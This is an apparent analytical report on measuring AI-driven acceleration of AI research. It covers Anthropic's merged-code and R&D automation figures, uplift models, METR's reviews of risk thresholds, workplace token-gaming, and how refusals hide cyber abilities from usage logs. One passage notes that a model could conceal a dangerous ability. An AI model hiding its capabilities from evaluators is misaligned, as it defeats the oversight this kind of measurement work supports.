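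Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, which it gives as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose during 2025, so including 2025 in the baseline would make the claim stronger.

The two figures are a little hard to reconcile. If each engineer merges eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times the old total. Engineers who hand most of their coding to Claude are unlikely to be writing 60% more code themselves. Either Claude's true share is higher, or automatically generated code makes up much of the rest.

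Engineers have to accept code before merging it, so Claude's share of merged code is strong evidence that it can write code skilled people will use. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one reason to merge bad work. But human review has become a bottleneck, and a Claude reviewer now also checks proposed changes, so engineers may read some changes less carefully than they once did before accepting them.

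The share of code written by AI is much weaker evidence of research ability, because the writer of a line of code may not have decided what it should do. Anthropic says its staff still set the goals but no longer need to supply the method. On the most open-ended tasks in Claude Code, the success rate without corrections reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged these sessions, and staff chose the tasks.

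In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That estimate could be far off, but Anthropic could measure the drop in errors.

### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as engineering. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. In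 August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work.

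The share of work that Claude leads (AL4) could have jumped from under 1% to 26% even if the average task moved up by less than one level. For example, if automation levels across tasks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level, an average of 2.8 means that only 0.8% of the work reaches AL4. Raising the average to 3.68 means that 26% reaches AL4 and 91% reaches AL3, close to Anthropic's August figures.

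The same arithmetic makes the index sensitive to generous ratings. If the raters scored every task 0.3 of a level too high, a true share of 11% would appear as 26%. Work records also capture some work more fully than other work, because an agent leaves a complete log, while a researcher who thinks of an experiment on the way home may leave no record of that thinking.

OpenAI's figures from the same month cover longer tasks, of four to eight hours. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI reported that more than half of the tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. This percentage excludes failed tasks, so if agents succeeded on 70% of all such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help. But an intervention could be anything from supplying a missing file name to taking over a failing task, so the figure doesn't establish the limit of what the agents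 could do alone.

Anthropic has also used records of its researchers' work to build a test of research judgement. It found 129 moments between January and March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem took an unproductive detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%.

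Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the staff. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly one time in ten and well the rest of the time, a model with these win rates would beat them about 24% of the time overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because every model was tested on the same moments. It suggests an ability that wouldn't appear in the usage logs, since the researchers hadn't asked Claude to choose the direction.

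### From eight times the code to twice the research

Thomas Kwa of METR tried in July 2026 to work out how much more research Anthropic's extra code represents. He estimated researcher uplift, where an uplift of two means that AI helps as much as if researchers did everything twice as fast. Kwa started from a standard economic model, called Cobb–Douglas, in which research output Y depends on code C and all other work N:

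Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, the uplift is

U = M^β

Kwa set β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked considered reasonable. With M at 8, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

This model assumes a particular answer to how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as ideas and analysis. A more general model lets that vary through the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher the more easily code can replace the other work. If AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive, then

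U = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Kwa knew M, so for each σ he could solve for g and U.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up g | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because the amount of code reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If code were of little use without more ideas, they would spend less time coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast. That would free a lot of time for ideas. If code could replace other work, they would spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the same amount of code. The uplift is most stable when M is about 7.4, so its stability here is partly luck.

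AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allowed for this, uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. All these versions assume that AI helps only with code, so the true figure could be higher. In Kwa's Cobb–Douglas model, making other work 1.3 times as productive raises uplift from 2.83 to 3.22.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it, with a central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code is inflated by the same factor, the eightfold rise becomes a rise of about 4.4 times. The coding share β matters just as much, so the table applies Kwa's simple formula to different values of β and the inflation factor.

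| Real increase in code | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4 times | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Even if every line of code is as good as before, uplift exceeds two only if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding. That much coding seems likely for engineers but less certain for people who mostly plan and interpret experiments.

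The bottom row corresponds to an objection from Kwa's colleague Nate Rush. He agrees that a twofold uplift for a single researcher is plausible, but thinks Kwa concluded too much from one measure. Rush argues that if AI makes code 1.5 times as long and about half of the code has very little value, engineers are producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code, and Kwa's argument fails. He also questions whose output the average covers, because if much of the new code comes from people building products, it is weak evidence about research.

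Kwa thinks most of the growth in code per person since late 2025 isn't due to AI writing longer code. AI already wrote most of the code at that time, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and the figure grew to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. In his experience, the newer models aren't much wordier than the older ones. This is a good reason to believe that output kept rising, but much of the added code could still have little value. His model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, which may not hold, because developers in METR's first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

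Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but the table supports a value somewhat below two nearly as well. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing how much time its researchers spent coding before AI and how they spend their time now.

### How progress can fall short of doubling

Anthropic's official assessments are more cautious. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview (the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic judged that the effect of AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress, and that the gains were more in engineering than in research judgement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that four months later, Anthropic still didn't believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, though it was significantly faster.

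Kwa's estimate doesn't contradict this, because progress in AI depends on computing power as well as people. He cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress P depends on researcher uplift U and the increase in computing power K:

P = U^0.55 × K^0.45

Anthropic's assessment covers only the acceleration due to AI, so K stays at 1. An uplift of 2.83 then makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 makes it 1.66 times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress would require an uplift of about 3.5.

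The share of work that Claude leads is consistent with these figures too. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the 26% of work at AL4 now takes people almost no time, the 64% at AL3 takes half as long as it did, and the remaining 10% takes as long as before. The work would then take 42% of its former time, an uplift of 2.4, and progress would be 1.6 times as fast.

Staff estimates are harder to reconcile. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about work they would have done anyway. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would have without AI. By Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold uplift would more than double the pace of progress, to 2.14 times. But Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, and the conflict would disappear if the median respondent's true uplift were below 3.5.

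So all of these claims can be true at once, but they may not be, because the exponent of 0.55 is uncertain. With an exponent of 0.7, Kwa's first estimate of 2.83 would already imply a doubling. Anthropic also hasn't published how it reached its conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether it used a similar calculation.

A threshold based on total progress is a poor guide to what a model can do. If Greenblatt's rule is right, a model could make every researcher three times as productive without crossing the threshold. Kwa thinks that an uplift of 3.5 would basically require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. A company that triples its computing power every year also speeds up its progress by a factor of about 1.6 each year without any help from AI.

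### Staff surveys in threshold decisions

Companies don't have a test that directly measures this acceleration, so they have asked their staff. Chan and colleagues point to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which includes results from an internal survey that asked whether the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher. Staff can draw on a lot of experience that no benchmark contains, but the question is hard to answer well because few people have tried to have a model do a junior colleague's whole job.

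METR reviewed how Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 Risk Report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's small sample, its framing, and how finely its questions distinguished between possible answers. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI might speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it. For example, a model might double a senior researcher's output even if no one would trust it to replace a junior researcher.

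Anthropic later gave METR more information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey questions, details of follow-up with participants and some results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Follow-up can show whether a participant who answered no had seen the model fail or had never tried it.

The two organisations still disagreed about the next report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data, so the disagreement isn't simply due to a lack of inside information.

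Anthropic has a conflict of interest that could bias its reports in either direction. It has a reason to exaggerate how much Claude speeds up research, because such claims may attract customers, investors and recruits. It also has a reason to be conservative, because crossing a threshold can mean extra safeguards, delays and attention from governments. The fourfold gain from the staff poll appeared in a public essay about AI's rapid progress, while the system card from the following month emphasised how far the company was from a doubling. Both could be honest, as the arithmetic above shows, but in each case the company chose the measure, collected the data and decided how much to discount the data.

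Survey respondents may also be biased if they know their answers could affect whether their employer can release a model they helped build. An outside organisation could reduce this problem by running the survey itself, keeping individual answers confidential and deciding in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold.

### What companies could report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of the extent and effects of automation in AI research. Some are experiments, such as comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Others come from a company's ordinary records, and several of those amount to usage data that outsiders have never seen.

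| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Other explanations | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for internal AI use | Rises relative to use by customers | More efficient models, changes in the market | Make rough estimates from spending |
| Computing's share of research spending | Rises relative to labour | Larger training runs, chip prices | Check accounts, if given access |
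| Researchers' time | Shifts from doing work to directing AI | New company priorities | Build the tracking software |
| Number of researchers | Falls | Funding, the labour market | Count staff from public profiles |
| Staff's estimates of their gains | Rise | Misjudgement, novelty | Design and run the survey |

A company's internal use of computing power is especially informative because computing power is expensive. A company that gives chips to its own research agents could have used those chips to serve paying customers. If it keeps doing this for months, it probably believes that the agents' work is worth more than the lost revenue. By comparison, a company gives up little to produce more lines of code.

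Comparing a company's own use with its customers' use helps separate automation from growth. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power for customers and 10 for its own agents. If these rise to 300 and 30, the company may only have grown. If they rise to 300 and 90, its agents are probably doing a larger share of the research. But the ratio of its own use to customers' use would also rise if the company withheld its best model from the public, and would fall if a more efficient model did the same research with less computing power.

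Computing's share of spending is easier to calculate but harder to interpret. A company that spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on other research costs has a share of 80%. If it adds a $5 billion training run, the share rises to 87%, even if AI does no more of the research than before. Chan and colleagues suggest combining the two measures to see whether the extra money goes to training models or to running them.

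Anthropic reported in September that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. It also reported that in one week of July, about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work, or about 12% counting only AI-driven research. These figures show the scale of internal use and some of the company's priorities, but they don't compare internal use with customers' use.

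Most of these measures also lag behind ability, because they record automation only once it has happened. They may also be misleading when research is almost fully automated. If AI did everything except choose the research direction, the measures would be close to their maximum while people still limited the pace. Automating that last step could then speed up progress dramatically but barely change the measures.

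California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but leave them a lot of discretion over what to include. Delaney and colleagues recommend a report every three months, and a full update within 14 days if a new model seriously undermines the previous safety argument. They want companies to disclose what fraction of software tasks a model can solve in the company's own code, and how spending on running AI for research compares with researchers' salaries. They also want surveys to record how long people take on each question, since very quick answers may be careless. Companies would have to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any evidence they left out.

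Outside checks depend on what evaluators can see and what they can publish. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR's experience suggests that this would help but leave some questions open. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what it showed.

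Anthropic could resolve part of the dispute over Kwa's estimate without revealing anything of that kind. It could take samples of code from before and after its engineers began relying on Claude, have a model delete every line the programs don't need, and publish the percentage removed from each sample.

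## Use under targets, mandates and social penalties

In early 2026 several large technology companies tracked how many tokens their employees used, and some employees responded by using far more than their work required in order to look productive, a practice called tokenmaxxing. This didn't make the models more capable, so these workplaces show how much incentives alone can change usage data.

### Leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

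A Meta employee used company data to build a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, named after Anthropic's Claude. It covered more than 85,000 employees and gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) cites a report in The Information that staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the top user used about 281 billion.

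That user's total averages about 108,000 tokens a second, around the clock. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters, so this is roughly a short novel every second, and nobody could have read more than a tiny fraction of it. Agents reread files and their own history as they work, so much of a total like this is probably the same text processed repeatedly, which makes it poor evidence of how many tasks anyone finished.

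Meta confirmed very little of this. It told Fortune, where Munis's article appeared, that the employee had chosen to take the leaderboard down without being asked by the company. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* adds that some staff left agents running for hours to raise their counts. In *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*, unnamed Meta engineers told Gergely that the people at the top were producing throwaway work. One suspected that Meta wanted records of use to train its own coding model. If that guess is right, Meta benefited even from use that produced no worthwhile work.

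Staff also had reasons to use AI besides the leaderboard. Meta's head of personnel had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January the company changed its performance reviews so that the highest performers could earn a 200% bonus.

Amazon had a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Unnamed employees told the newspaper that they felt a lot of pressure, and that some people used MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents, just to increase their token counts. In Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026), the employees describe their colleagues' behaviour, so at least part of this evidence is second-hand. Roytburg (2026), in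 *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that Amazon had told staff their token counts wouldn't affect performance reviews, but that several employees suspected managers of looking anyway. That suspicion alone would be enough to change what people did.

Amazon has since confirmed more than Meta did. Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* quotes a spokesperson who said the company had shut down KiroRank, a token leaderboard that employees had built informally. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Unnamed employees are still the only source for the needless tasks, though Treadwell's message suggests that some staff were doing them.

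In a memo published in October 2026, Amazon told its engineers that token counts and lines of code are "deeply flawed" measures of productivity. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that Amazon also said in the memo that usage measures correlate well with the outputs that matter, and that managers could keep using them with care. Both claims can be true, because token counts can track output fairly well until managers start watching them, and less well afterward. An engineer normally uses a lot of tokens mainly because she has a lot of work that suits AI, but if her manager is watching the count, she may also use them to look busy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

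The memo sensibly says that an engineer whose work doesn't benefit from AI should document why and tell her manager, and it calls this "a finding, not a failing". A written reason can distinguish an engineer who tried the tool and saw it fail from one who never opened it, which a usage log can't do.

### Minimum spending and budget caps

Fear of a low count may distort use as much as the desire for a high one. An engineer at Microsoft told Gergely that they inflated their token use to avoid seeming to use too little AI. They asked an agent questions already answered in the documentation, had it prototype features they never meant to build, and gave it work they could have done much faster by hand. An engineer at Salesforce described a desktop widget that showed a minimum expected spend of $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Staff there could also look up what any colleague had spent, and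 many aimed to spend slightly more than the average.

If enough people aim to spend slightly more than the average, the average keeps rising. Spending would then climb smoothly for months with no new model and no change in anyone's trust. Anthropic inferred an overhang from a similar curve of growing autonomy.

These accounts come from a handful of engineers who spoke to a critic of the practice, so they show that tokenmaxxing happened but not how common it was. Usage targets may also help people discover what a system can do. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg quotes, considers AI tools very powerful and thinks most people won't change how they work without an incentive. A target raises knowledge (k), one of the five conditions for observing use, and so makes use of a capable system more likely, but it also increases the use of systems that don't work.

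Shopify seems to have kept more of the benefit. Its head of engineering told Gergely that the company renamed its leaderboard a usage dashboard to discourage competition, and he talks to the heaviest users to see what they are doing. He learned more from asking whose tokens were the most expensive than who used the most, because developers with expensive tokens tended to be doing in-depth work.

Budget caps, by contrast, hold use down. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget by April, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per AI coding tool. *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (Lung, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the cap to Bloomberg and said staff could ask permission to exceed it.

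Uber's own figures suggest that use rose despite the cap. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reports that total spending has been stable since April, while weekly requests to agents have grown 9.4 times since February. Some of that growth came before the cap. But the cost of 1,000 requests on the same model has fallen by nearly 34% since April, so if spending was flat and all requests became cheaper at that rate, the number of requests rose by about half over the same period.

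Uber saved money by sending small tasks to cheaper models, limiting sessions to 400,000 tokens, and keeping text that a model had already processed in storage for an hour instead of five minutes. Engineers could also see the cost of a session as they worked. They were delegating more to agents, but someone who followed only Uber's spending would have concluded that enthusiasm for agents had levelled off.

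The benefit of the extra requests is less clear. In May, Uber's chief executive said agents built about 10% of code. By August, agents accounted for more than 70% of proposed code changes, though the two figures may not count the same thing. Mint's *Uber's AI bill got so high* quotes the chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, as saying that the link between such statistics and more useful features for customers "is not there yet".

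A company can also stop its employees from using a capable system. Microsoft gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code in December 2025. Mint, citing The Verge, reports that the company later told them to replace it with Microsoft's own GitHub Copilot by 30 June. Logged use of Claude Code at Microsoft would then collapse in July. Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026) reports that Microsoft also gave each division a token budget that month and made a cheaper model the default. Neither decision is evidence that Claude had become worse at programming.

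### A mandate to double output

A target for finished work should be harder to game than a token target, which rewards effort. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such target in detail. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineering productivity within 12 months by adopting AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit developers' token use.

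The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Most of their results cover the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. On average, these developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests by the end.

| Measure | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
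| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests of ten lines or fewer | 31% | 22% |
| Active days per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Activity outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The figures mostly suggest that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew by a factor of about 1.7, very small ones became rarer, and the number of files in each stayed the same. However, AI tools may write longer code for the same job. The typical pull request would contain less work than before only if code for the same job had become more than 1.7 times as long, and estimates of the extra code in METR's first trial range from below that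 figure to above it. Longer code is less likely to explain the whole increase in output, because developers were changing about 2.4 times as many lines a month in total.

Developers were active on about one more day a month, and He et al. attribute at most a fifth of the increase to these extra days.

The effect of pressure is harder to separate from the effect of AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Everyone faced the same target, so pressure alone should have raised everyone's output soon after the announcement, but output rose by only about 10% then. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. By April 2026, AI use accounted for a 1.46-fold increase in output in the researchers'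 preferred model.

Output grew by a factor of 2.09, which is 1.46 from individual AI use multiplied by about 1.43 from whatever raised output across the company, whether or not a person's own AI use had changed. These company-wide causes could include mounting pressure as the deadline approached, better models and faster automated review. On a logarithmic scale, individual AI use accounts for about half of the growth, and pressure could account for anything from very little to most of the other half.

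Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain, because developers weren't randomly assigned to start using AI, and those who started early had already been far more productive than their colleagues. Someone who adopts AI in a burst of enthusiasm may also start working harder that month. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave average increases of 14% and 18%, though the 18% increase wasn't statistically significant. He and colleagues argue, reasonably, that these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but the estimated size of the effect still depends heavily on the choice of method.

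The merge and revert rates suggest that quality didn't collapse. The researchers describe both as stable, although the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became slightly less common as a share of the total. But human review declined so much that a merge in 2026 was weaker evidence of quality than one in 2024. The revert rate also excludes faults that nobody noticed or that someone fixed in a later pull request.

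The best evidence about the tools' ability is a comparison within the company. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase was not statistically significant. The company applied the same target to both, so pressure is unlikely to explain the difference. The tools probably worked better on newer code, which also used more modern technology. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down on large, mature projects.

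The study is much less useful for judging a particular model. The researchers tried to measure the effects of three model releases, then repeated the analysis with a fake release in August 2025, when no new model came out. They found as large an effect for the fake release as for the real ones, because everyone's use was rising throughout.

The cost also doesn't suggest that most of the use was wasteful. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. Each additional pull request came with about $45 of extra spending. That excludes Cursor and the time people spent on reviews, but it is small compared with an engineer's wages. Thirty days of use by Meta's top user would have cost about $1.4 million at the price Munis uses.

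### People who hide their use or avoid it

Some people have the opposite incentive, because colleagues may think less of them for using AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants in total. In one, people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell their manager. In another, participants gave worse ratings to employees who had received help from AI than to those who had received other help or none, which suggests that the worry was justified. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job.

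These were mostly judgements about imaginary people, but *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) tested what workers do when a real opportunity is at stake. Almog hired 450 remote workers in the United States to categorise images with AI recommendations, and an evaluator's feedback affected whether they would get more work. Workers followed the AI less, and were less accurate, when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it. The recommendations were equally good for everyone, so the drop in use came entirely from concern about how it would look. Image categorisation is a narrow task, and the effect may be much larger or smaller in an office where people know each other.

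Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries for the 2024 Work Trend Index. Among those who used AI at work, 52% were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, and 53% worried that using it on important work made them look replaceable. Attitudes may have changed since then, particularly at companies with usage targets.

Employees can feel pressure to use AI and embarrassment about using it at the same time. The newsletter Big Technology quotes an Amazon employee who feared being placed in the company's performance management system for not using AI for documents when teammates did. In the same article, a longtime product manager complains that AI-written documents are obvious and full of language that would once have earned a rebuke. Shopify's chief executive, who expects all staff to use AI, has criticised "slop grenades", his term for AI-generated emails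 and code that leave colleagues with more to review. Employees at such companies have good reason to use AI when managers track it, but also to hide that use from colleagues who read the results.

Someone who avoids AI leaves no record, but someone who hides their use may do so through a personal account. The employer's logs then miss the work, while the AI company's logs contain it, perhaps as private use. Records can also miss a lot even when nobody hides their use. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the tool logs showed no AI use by 113 developers, but 36 of them had submitted at least one pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written. When the researchers counted those 36 as users, the estimated effect of AI grew.

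Lack of training also keeps use below what the systems would allow. In the Microsoft and LinkedIn survey, only 39% of people who used AI at work had received AI training from their employer. At the company He and colleagues studied, the effect grew over time, and developers had roughly doubled their output after nine months of use. This suggests that practice matters, although better models may have contributed. A company that gave its staff a tool without any help and looked at the results after four weeks would probably greatly underestimate what the tool can do.

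When access is free, people will try a tool on jobs they don't expect it to do well, so use is less informative, while non-use is more informative because price can't explain it. If developers with unlimited free tokens, training and an output target still do some kind of work by hand, the tools are probably bad at it, or the work is too risky to delegate. The same observation would be much weaker evidence in a company that charges each team for tokens.

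### Correcting the inference

In Case C of the earlier reasoning, where people earn rewards for use regardless of results, ending the rewards should in principle show who keeps using AI without them. In practice, a new pressure often arrives when a target ends. Amazon closed its leaderboard and told staff not to use AI needlessly in the same month, so a fall in use might have included useful work that people now felt nervous about. Comparing tasks helps because, if the target was the only reason for some of the use, prototypes that nobody wanted should disappear while bug fixes continue.

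Use is also more convincing when the user has to give something up for it. Meta's 60 trillion tokens may have cost the company more than $100 million, by Gergely's estimate, but the people running the agents paid nothing. An engineer at Uber who is close to the $1,500 cap has to decide which jobs to use her remaining tokens on, or ask for more. The jobs she still delegates are ones she expects the agent to do well. Users could also give up time, or pay, as the developers who turned down METR's study did.

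The next step is to count results that someone has checked. Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive* reports that Amazon now looks at product launches and successful changes to its live software. These are better measures than token counts, but they depend on much besides AI. He and colleagues' study also shows how a check can weaken as the amount of work grows. Tests written in advance by someone with no stake in the target would be more reliable.

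Finally, an analyst can compare groups that use the same model for the same work under different incentives. Amazon's memo encourages managers to check whether people at the 90th percentile of use on their teams produce more than those at the 10th. That is a good start, but the two groups may have different jobs.

Suppose a company has two divisions of 200 engineers that both use the same model to convert old programs to a new language. Division A has a weekly usage target and division B doesn't. The company then drops the target, keeps the model and budget the same, and checks whose converted programs pass tests that another team wrote beforehand.

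| Engineers | Division A | Division B |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users while A had a target | 170 (85%) | 80 (40%) |
| Weekly users two months after it ended | 100 (50%) | 80 (40%) |
| Of these, users with a program that passed | 60 (30%) | 56 (28%) |

The raw figures differ by 45 percentage points, although the model is the same. After both corrections, they differ by two points. This is a useful check, because if A's rate had stayed far above B's, something other than the target, such as easier programs, would have to explain the gap.

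About 30% of engineers demonstrably got working conversions from the model. This is a minimum, because the other 140 engineers in division A include some who never learned to prompt the model well and some who hide their use of it. To estimate how many of the 140 could have had their latest conversion done by the model, the company could pick 20 of them at random and have a skilled colleague attempt each one's latest conversion with the same model. If ten of the programs passed, the model could probably have handled the latest conversion for about 70 of the 140. Adding the 60 who already succeeded gives 130 engineers, or 65% of the division. With a sample of only 20, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%, so the company would do well to test more than 20 before deciding how much of the work to delegate.

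## Dangerous abilities: incidents, misuse reports and silence

Evaluators worry most about whether a model can break into well-defended computers or help someone make a dangerous virus. This is much harder to find out than whether it can convert old programs, which a company can test by asking a skilled colleague to try. Few users want help causing such harm, safeguards block most of those who ask, and people who succeed hide it. A system that was concealing a dangerous ability wouldn't show it either. Records of ordinary use will therefore look much the same whether or not a model has these abilities.

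### Refusals as censored data

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers hadn't known about.

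OpenAI got its published results for Astra with the access it gives to vetted defenders, but most customers have a more restricted version. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), that version reviews and patches code but refuses more advanced requests, such as building a working demonstration of an attack. Reading every public conversation with Astra would therefore reveal almost nothing of the ability that made OpenAI delay parts of its release.

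Statisticians call data censored when a limit hides the values beyond it. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kg shows 150 for everyone heavier. A refusal has a similar effect on a usage log, because the log shows that someone asked but not what the model would have done.

OpenAI's tests of an earlier model show how much advanced cybersecurity work can be missing from a model's ordinary use. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for such work. A version for vetted defenders answered 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, answered 95%.

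Suppose users send 10,000 such requests to a model that answers 150 of them, and 90 of the answers work. If the model would have failed at everything it refused, its success rate across all 10,000 is 0.9%. If it would have succeeded at everything it refused, the rate is 99.4%. The 60% success rate on answered requests may not apply to the refused ones, because the model probably answers the requests that look most harmless, and those may also be the easiest. If it instead answered 9,500 requests and 5,700 of the answers worked, the overall rate would be between 57% and 62%.

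Results from GPT-5.6-Cyber would be an imperfect substitute for the missing results from GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two models differ in ability as well as in what they refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the permissive model, is also better at turning known flaws into working attacks.

Refusals also discourage people from asking. A defender who has had ten requests refused will probably use another tool for the eleventh, and then the log won't even contain the request. In the earlier case A, where the task is profitable and users can check the results, seeing no use lowered the estimated probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 10%. If the model answered only 1.5% of requests regardless of its ability, seeing no use would lower it only to 49.7%.

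### What an espionage campaign proved

Incidents can reveal an ability despite this missing data, because one verified success shows that it exists. But it is hard to work out how much the model contributed to that success.

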